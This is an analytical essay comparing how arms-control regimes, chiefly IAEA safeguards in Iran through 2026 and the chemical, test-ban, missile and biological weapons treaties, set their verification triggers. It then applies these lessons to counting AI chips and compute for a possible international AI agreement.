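Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, so the agency had a good count of Iran's uranium for the next four years. It did not have a good count of Iran's centrifuges. If Iran had stored spare centrifuges somewhere, the agency might have noticed only when uranium went missing because Iran was feeding it into them.

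The IAEA counted Iran's uranium precisely. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, or 98%, and the agency estimated the rest based partly on past operating records. If the whole stock was enriched to 60%, it contained 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The unverified 8 kg would account for about a fifth of one significant quantity.

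Uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapon grade, which is usually taken as about 90%. Natural uranium has roughly 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 60% there are two others for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90% there is one for every nine. Enrichment removes the other atoms, so Iran had done nearly all the work needed to reach weapon grade. No other NPT state without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium at 60%.

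### The finding and the attack

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. It also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not base the finding on the 60% uranium, the stock that most worried other governments. That stock had broken the 2015 deal but, as Iran correctly said, the NPT does not prohibit enriching to that level.

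Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at Fordow. That day it declared a plant at Isfahan to the agency, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on the 13th, and the United States joined on the 22nd. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

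The three European parties to the 2015 deal started the snapback process on 28 August, seven weeks before the provision expired. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities, including those that had been attacked. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members then voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and six earlier resolutions came back into force in late September. They require Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing and to let the agency verify the suspension.

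Snapback worked as intended in that no veto stopped it, but it did not restore inspections. The deadline had also forced the European governments to use their strongest penalty that autumn or lose it, when patience might have been more useful.

The Board still had not reported its June finding to the Security Council. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western powers, lists a series of meetings at which the Board put this off to give Iran more time. The Board finally ordered the report on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto any new measure in the Council.

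The escalation therefore ran in almost the reverse of its intended order. The bombing began a day after the finding, and sanctions returned three months later. The referral, which is supposed to precede both, took almost 15 months, and by then it could add little except a formal record.

### Where the uranium is now

In November 2025, Grossi told the Board that Iran had let inspectors back into many of its undamaged sites but not the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after the latest round of indirect US-Iranian talks, which Grossi had attended as a technical adviser, and inspections stopped again. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, and they carried out no inspections between the Board's June and September 2026 meetings.

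The agency therefore cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, and in February the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under attack.

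The new Isfahan enrichment plant is an even larger gap, although declared plants are normally easy to inspect. Diplomats think it is in the same tunnels, but according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Between 2021 and 2025 the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuges, and it has now lost track of the uranium as well. Its timeliness goal for checking high-enriched uranium is one month, but almost 18 months have passed since the attacks began.

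Access alone would not restore the earlier certainty. If inspectors eventually recovered 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had destroyed it or buried it in rubble, and this might be true. The former officials interviewed for *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* considered the extent of access crucial. Inspectors would need to examine damaged containers and debris, and still look for material elsewhere.

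No breakthrough followed the Board's November 2026 meeting. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged installations.

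### Iran's reasons, and the replies

Iran argues that normal inspections became impossible when other countries bombed the sites due for inspection. In February 2026 it told the agency that safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats, and inconsistent with its essential security. In August its nuclear chief demanded an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran has also tied access to its negotiations with the United States. After an interim deal in June, Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they would do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

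Iran's most serious objection to resuming inspections is that the results could help an attacker choose targets. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and receives the agency's reports. In November, Iran told member states that it had no solid guarantee that the results would not be used this way, and cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

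The agency and the Western powers answer that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four powers acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but said there was no longer any technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran also had a protocol for the attacked sites, the Cairo agreement, but terminated it. Some obligations don't require a site visit. Iran could submit the overdue report on its uranium from Tehran, and the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design there too.

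Iran reasonably fears that inspections would reveal targets, particularly at a plant whose location the agency does not know. After two rounds of attacks in nine months, the second just after negotiations, it has more reason to expect another attack than to trust diplomatic assurances. But this fear is a weaker reason for keeping inspectors away from research reactors whose location has been public for decades. It also cannot explain why Iran ended an agreement that Grossi had negotiated with its concerns in mind. Iran is probably both protecting its sites and using the uncertainty about its uranium as leverage in negotiations, and an inspector cannot distinguish the two motives from outside.

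### Did formal accusations make Iran less cooperative?

Iran has repeatedly answered formal steps against it by reducing access or enlarging its programme, though not every time:

| Pressure on Iran | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| February 2006: the Board reports it to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| June 2020: the Board calls for access to undeclared sites | Agreed in August to visits at two sites |
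| September 2021: Western powers plan a Board resolution | Extended some monitoring; they dropped the plan |
| November 2024: the Board passes a resolution | Announced an expansion of its programme |
| June 2025: the Board finds non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment site |
| August–September 2025: the snapback clock runs | Signed the Cairo agreement |
| September–November 2025: sanctions return and the Board passes a resolution | Declared the Cairo agreement void, then formally ended it |

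Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* describes the bargain of 2021, and the US State Department's *Quad Joint Statement on the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran* (2024) records Iran's reaction three years later. Iran made its largest concessions when it could still avoid a penalty, and it retaliated once the penalty had arrived. Even the 2020 case partly fits this pattern, because the Board had passed its resolution but the Council had not restored the sanctions. This suggests that governments have more leverage while a trigger is pending than after they have used it. But threats eventually stop working if nobody carries them out, and Iran's concessions in 2021 and 2025 were small and short-lived.

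The table does not prove that the accusations caused the retreats, because the Board usually passes resolutions when cooperation is already poor. The largest deliberate reduction in monitoring, in February 2021, followed American sanctions and the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, not a Board finding. Russia (2025) opposed the November 2025 resolution, arguing that Grossi's report contained no request for one, and Iran blamed that resolution for ending the Cairo agreement. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to implement it. Iran's cooperation also got worse during the 15 months when the Board held back its report to the Security Council.

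The attack of June 2025 began the day after the Board's vote on the 12th. An air campaign takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the vote cannot have set the attack in motion. It may still have made the attack easier to justify, and Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. If governments expect a finding to lead to an attack, Board members who oppose an attack have a reason to vote against the finding even when it is accurate, and the accused state has a reason to move its material before the vote.

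Comparing Iran with Iraq and North Korea also gives suspected states little reason to admit inspectors. Iraq let inspectors search in 2002, and the United States invaded the following March. Iran let them verify nearly all its uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States bombed the country. North Korea expelled them and built nuclear weapons, and nobody has attacked it. Other factors explain much of the difference, including the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. Still, the IAEA can offer a suspected state confidentiality and fair treatment, but it cannot promise that its own members will not attack.

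## How do other arms control regimes set their triggers?

At the IAEA, inspectors find a discrepancy, the Director General reports it to the Board, and the Board decides by majority vote whether to accuse the state. The negotiators of other treaties divided these jobs differently, partly because chemicals, explosions, missiles and germs leave different kinds of evidence.

| Regime | What parties declare | What the verifier measures | What triggers escalation | Who can block it |
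|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, and plants that make listed chemicals above set amounts | Destruction of declared weapons; spot checks at plants | A party's request to inspect any place in another party's territory | Three-quarters of the Executive Council |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | Almost nothing | Tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces | A suspicious event and a party's request for an inspection | Any 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting in favour |
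| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Every missile covered, with its location | Numbers and types | A count that does not match, or a banned type | Either party |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary reports | Nothing | A complaint to the UN Security Council | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

### Chemical weapons: an inspection unless the Council objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The drafters therefore put the chemicals of greatest concern on three lists, called schedules, and set annual amounts above which a state must declare the plant that makes them. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*,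 explains the system, and the treaty's verification annex supplies the figures for Schedule 2:

| Chemicals | Example | Plant must be declared above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams a year |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, not made in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
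| Schedule 3: made in large quantities | Phosgene | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

These amounts mostly reflect how common a chemical is in industry, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity reflects how much nuclear material a weapon needs. A government does not have to declare a factory for making 29 tonnes of phosgene a year.

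OPCW inspectors visit declared plants to check that the declarations are true. By June 2014, they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the strict accountancy the IAEA applies to plutonium does not suit chemistry, so inspectors rely mostly on spot checks. Declared weapons are the exception, because inspectors can count the shells and watch workers destroy them. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that had been declared by then.

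The schedules can also lag behind the development of new chemical weapons. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is scheduled, but routine declarations are based on the schedules. Novichok nerve agents were therefore illegal as weapons from the start, yet states did not have to declare them until June 2020, two years after an attacker used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England.

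The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to address suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its point of entry, and it may not refuse the inspection. The 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

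Under the verification annex, the state may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them inside the site's perimeter, but within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave. Counting the minimum notice period, inspectors can wait up to five days for access, compared with 24 days under the 2015 Iran deal.

No state has requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would have to reveal some of what it knew, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused state could say they had cleared it. The Council reviews afterwards whether the request was abusive and may consider making the accuser pay part of the cost. The accused state could also respond with its own challenge. Bertha adds that the problem grows with time, because the first challenge inspection will attract enormous attention and an inconclusive result could discredit the whole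 procedure. IAEA special inspections have become rare for similar reasons.

Governments can also take the milder step of asking for a clarification, which is due within 10 days. The OPCW treats many lapses as administrative deficiencies, and Trapp recalls that it wanted to avoid calling them non-compliance so as not to create political animosity. That made sense at the end of 1999, when almost a third of the initial declarations were still overdue, often because governments were unprepared or did not know what was required of them. When evidence emerged of chemical weapons use in Syria, the OPCW and the UN set up special investigations instead of using the challenge procedure.

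The voting rule makes it hard for a divided Council to protect a suspected state, but it has no effect until a government requests an inspection. An international official can ask for a special inspection at the IAEA, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention only a state can issue the challenge, and it has to accept the diplomatic consequences.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Newsday, and other countries helped remove and destroy about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

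From 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was accurate or complete (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Its staff raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 were still unresolved in June 2025 (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). The staff had to report on Syria every month to the Executive Council and the Security Council (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026), so governments knew for a decade that the declaration was unreliable. In 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights under the Convention, but this did not produce the missing weapons either.

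After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access to sites and more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017. The OPCW has reason to believe that Syria has about 100 sites beyond the 26 it declared. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the OPCW's head praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

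The OPCW's staff were right not to certify the declaration, but a challenge inspection might not have found the weapons sooner. The accuser would have had to pick the right place among about 100 in a country at war, and Syria could have used the five days to move a few dozen bombs. Inspectors got in because the government changed, as with the reactor at Dair Alzour.

### Nuclear tests: no inspection unless the Council agrees

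The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans an event, a nuclear explosion, so states have no stockpile to declare. Verification relies on about 300 sensor stations worldwide, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Tremors from an underground explosion show roughly where it happened and how large it was, but only radioactive traces can prove that it was nuclear, and a well-sealed test may release none. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore allows on-site inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. Any party can request one, using data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own intelligence. The Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.

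The test-ban treaty reverses the rule for chemical weapons. Negotiators called the chemical procedure "red light", because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it, and the test-ban procedure "green light", because the inspection needs approval. The difference matters most when many governments prefer not to take sides, since abstentions help a chemical inspection go ahead but help block a test-ban inspection. A chemical inspection goes ahead if 11 of the 41 members fail to vote against it, while a test-ban inspection is blocked if 22 of the 51 fail to vote for it.

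The IAEA Board's June 2025 vote on Iran shows how much the voting rule can matter. Of the Board's 35 members, 19 (54%) voted for the finding and three (9%) voted against. If the vote had been on an inspection request, the request would have failed under the test-ban rule, which requires 59% in favor. It would have gone ahead under the chemical weapons rule, which blocks an inspection only if 75% vote against it.

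There is a reasonable case for the test-ban treaty's stricter rule. Earthquakes and mining blasts also shake the ground, so an automatic inspection after every ambiguous signal would produce many false alarms, and the monitoring stations give the Council some evidence before it votes. No comparable network exists for chemical weapons, so an inspection may be the only way to get evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, the burden reverses once inspectors are on the ground. They submit a progress report within the first 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it.

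Nobody can demand an inspection under this procedure yet, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after all 44 named states ratify it. Eight had not ratified when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The stations, however, already operate and share their data.

### Missiles: each side counts the other's

Missiles were easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to verify, because a missile is several metres long, comes from one of a few factories and can carry a serial number. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, announced in advance when it would destroy them, and reported each move within 48 hours of completing it. Each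 could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that.

The negotiators also had to prevent secret production. American inspectors stayed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20 in its canister. The Americans therefore scanned canisters as they left the factory, using equipment that could tell the two missiles apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Researchers hope to check AI workloads while revealing similarly little about them.

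Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but its missile ban remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it no longer had the right to inspect anything under the treaty. The two sides could discuss the accusation in a joint commission, where either could block a decision. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers and journalists, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August. Although the treaty collapsed, Baker counts this kind of case as a success for verification because the violation was discovered.

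New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, sent each other thousands of notifications, and could each make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Because the inspectors chose the missile, a false figure for any missile risked being detected.

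New START had no permanent monitoring at missile factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was because such monitoring was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then. It also describes how inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and how Russia formally halted them in August 2022. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying, because it had refused to reschedule inspections and the joint commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the limits, although neither could inspect the other's bases to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

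In a bilateral treaty, each party verifies the other's compliance and can accuse it of a violation without asking a council. But the treaty's commission works by consensus, so the accused party can block any joint finding. The accuser can then tolerate the violation, respond in kind or leave the treaty. This arrangement worked while both governments wanted the limits and neither wanted to give the other a reason to stop inspections.

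### When an inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors see everything because inspectors who see enough to verify compliance may also learn enough to help an enemy. The paper uses this transparency-security trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. It finds the common explanation, that governments expect each other to cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors full access.

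Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, an agreement deters the first state from cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit the state loses when its cheating becomes known, *G* is its gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 70 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the monitor must detect at least 56% of unfinished efforts if λ is 10%. If the weapon takes longer to build and λ is 5%, detecting 21% is enough.

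That is the minimum transparency, but there is also a maximum. If transparency exceeds it, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example were 40%, the two sides could make a deal about the slow weapon but not about the fast one. In the model, without the trade-off there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

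Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in the naval treaties between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so governments could monitor compliance through spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

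In Iraq after 1991, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iran has similarly complained that inspections could help an attacker choose targets.

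The INF negotiations are harder to interpret. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. A narrower plan, limited to one factory and using a special sensor, lowered the risk. But Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength, while the secrets inside the factories had hardly changed. The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy therefore depends partly on who judges it, and a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite secrecy.

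### Managed access

Negotiators can ease the trade-off through managed access, which limits what inspectors see once they are inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty by measures such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The inspectors' report describes how much access and cooperation they received, so the Council can take heavy restrictions into account.

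A state can also let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings, one of which contains a forbidden laboratory. Inspectors who enter five have a 25% chance of finding it, and those who enter 15 have a 75% chance but see three times as much of the site. In this case, managed access reveals less but also lowers the chance of detection. The scanner at Votkinsk was a better solution because it let inspectors check for the banned missile without revealing other details.

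A neutral inspectorate can also help if it tells the accuser only whether the other side is complying. Both states have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. Iraq had good reason to suspect that there were spies among the inspectors it admitted.

### Biological weapons: no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification body. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a large secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no other party had a right to inspect the plant. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed the programme.

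In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Critics saw these objections as excuses, but both can be true. If they are, the trade-off between transparency and security is severe, because visits intrusive enough to expose secrets could still miss violations.

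The trade-off is severe in biology because a weapons programme can look much like ordinary work. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and technicians can clean it before inspectors arrive. A tonnage threshold would be of little use, since a small sample can grow into a large stock within days or weeks. To tell peaceful use from weapons use, inspectors might have to examine the strains and production methods. Managed access is difficult because these are often what a company most wants to protect.

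Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the Security Council, as Russia's did in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments considered the accusation baseless, but the Council had no inspectors' report that could have settled the matter.

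### Choosing something that inspectors can count

Objects are easiest to verify when they are large, rare and countable, and when a state needs a long time to make them or to convert civilian equipment to the same use. A battleship meets all these conditions, and a long-range missile meets most. Nerve agents meet fewer, though inspectors can count the shells filled with them. A bacterial culture meets none. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two problems that civilian uses create. If inspectors cannot easily tell a military use from a civilian one, they need more intrusive access. If the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, that access reveals more secrets.

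When a weapon is hard to monitor directly, negotiators can sometimes limit something else it requires. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. Production is slow and usually takes place in a few large plants, while bomb-making can be done in a small building on any military base and look like ordinary explosives testing. Similarly, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles, bombers and launchers but never the warheads in storage, which are much less of a threat without a means of delivery.

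Counting such a substitute works only as long as the weapon depends on it. If a country had found a way to deliver warheads without missiles or bombers, New START's counts could have been accurate and still left out those warheads. Novichok agents exposed a similar gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and the parties took two years after the Skripal attack to close it.

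## What could be counted in AI, and where would the threshold lie?

Governments that want an agreement on AI are worried about what models can do. Inspectors cannot count abilities, so they would have to count something that the abilities depend on. The candidates are the inputs that developers need to build and run a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rated six of them by how specialised they are to large-scale AI and how large a physical footprint they have:

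| Input | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

An input with a large footprint is hard to hide. A specialised input is less intrusive to inspect because inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

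Algorithms are about as specialised as chips, but an engineer can carry one abroad on a memory stick. Developers train small models on much the same text as large ones, and copying a dataset leaves the original in place. Electricity use is harder to conceal, since a large data centre often has its own substation or a power station next door. But factories use electricity too, and an operator could spread its chips over many sites so that no single site stands out. Water use is even less useful as a measure, because evaporative cooling takes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, while a data centre with chillers may need none.

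Staff are a less obvious candidate for counting. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that fairly few people can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Signs of such recruitment could alert an intelligence service, but they would not give inspectors a quantity to account for. They would also be less useful if AI systems took over the research.

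High-end chips are the only input that rates well on both criteria. According to Barnett, a few factories make nearly all of them, using memory and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. A verifier could count new chips as they leave the factory, much as American inspectors watched the gate at Votkinsk. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially if smugglers moved them or a government keeps them on a military site.

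### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that declared, permitted activity explains all large-scale use of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version in which each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the register, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This resembles a material balance, with chip-hours instead of kilograms and unexplained chip-hours instead of MUF.

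Baker and colleagues used the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness to define four tasks. For correctness, the verifier checks that models and their outputs came from the computations the operator declared, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. For completeness, it checks that known data centres ran no other computations, and that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A rule that only capped how much computing power each state could own would need less checking. The verifier would need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden chips, but would not have to know what any chip was doing.

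Diversion is much harder to verify for chip-hours than for plutonium, because every chip is still in its rack on the day of the inventory and the inspector has no physical shortfall to measure. Nor can anyone recover missing chip-hours later, the way the operator at Tokai recovered plutonium from its gloveboxes. The only product is the trained model, which is a file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and warns that it could be infeasible to verify that a state had deleted every copy. The accounts therefore need to expose a forbidden run before it finishes, and an annual balance would be far too slow for that.

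### What the IAEA's own tools could offer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It assesses feasibility by how technically complex the tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing and able to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within about a year.

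Krawec rated the feasibility of a public database of open information as high, because independent researchers could build one for AI without anybody's permission. The IAEA's version collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Krawec rated the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium. Some states send the IAEA trade data that they are not obliged to report, and AI companies similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. But this reporting depends on the companies' willingness to continue.

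Krawec gave a low rating to hardware inventories, the closest match to material accountancy. Data centre operators or AI developers would list their chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The obstacle is the lack of a central body that could demand such a list and keep it confidential.

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work, argues that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. *Summary* assumes that governments have already agreed to let the inspectors in, so its claim is compatible with Krawec's low rating.

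The ratings also measure how easily somebody could adopt a tool, not how much it would reveal. A database of announcements and patents might show that a company was building a data centre, but not whether 5% of its chips were doing undeclared work. An inventory would at least show how many chips there were. To estimate training compute from that count, the verifier would also need to know how fast the chips were, what they were used for and for how long.

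### From chips to FLOP

The calculation has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% performs 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, in a day of 86,400 seconds. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in several American laws, takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which could mean 29,000 chips for 100 days or 2,900 chips for 1,000 days.

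If a country has a million of these chips and the verifier can explain 95% of their time, the unexplained 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips. Those could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> run in about 58 days, or six such runs in a year. To rule out a single run a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chips' time.

Some of the gap would be harmless. Chips break down or stand idle between jobs, and a few spare hours on each of a million chips are much less useful than 50,000 chips side by side, because chips training a model constantly exchange data. But Scher and Thiergart warn about distributed training, in which separate clusters work on the same model. This could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips do a large run together. One group of that size would need about 580 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and ten would need about 58.

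Even an accurate count of chips leaves the other terms uncertain. A chip's peak speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Under a threshold based only on the number of operations, 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, although 8-bit numbers carry less information.

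Operators have more scope to cheat by misreporting utilisation. Suppose an operator reports that its permitted work ran at 30% utilisation when it actually ran at 40%. The work took only three-quarters of the declared time, so a quarter of the chip-hours were free for something else. To catch this, the verifier has to know how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved technical problems.

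The statistics of the eight-tonne reprocessing plant apply here too. If the accounts for a million chips had a standard error of 1% over 100 days, and the verifier accepted false alarms 5% of the time, the smallest diversion it would catch 95% of the time would be 3.29 million chip-days. That is about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a 1% error would almost be small enough to detect one run at the threshold. At the reprocessing plant, the same percentage error meant that a diversion had to reach 33 significant quantities a year to be caught as reliably.

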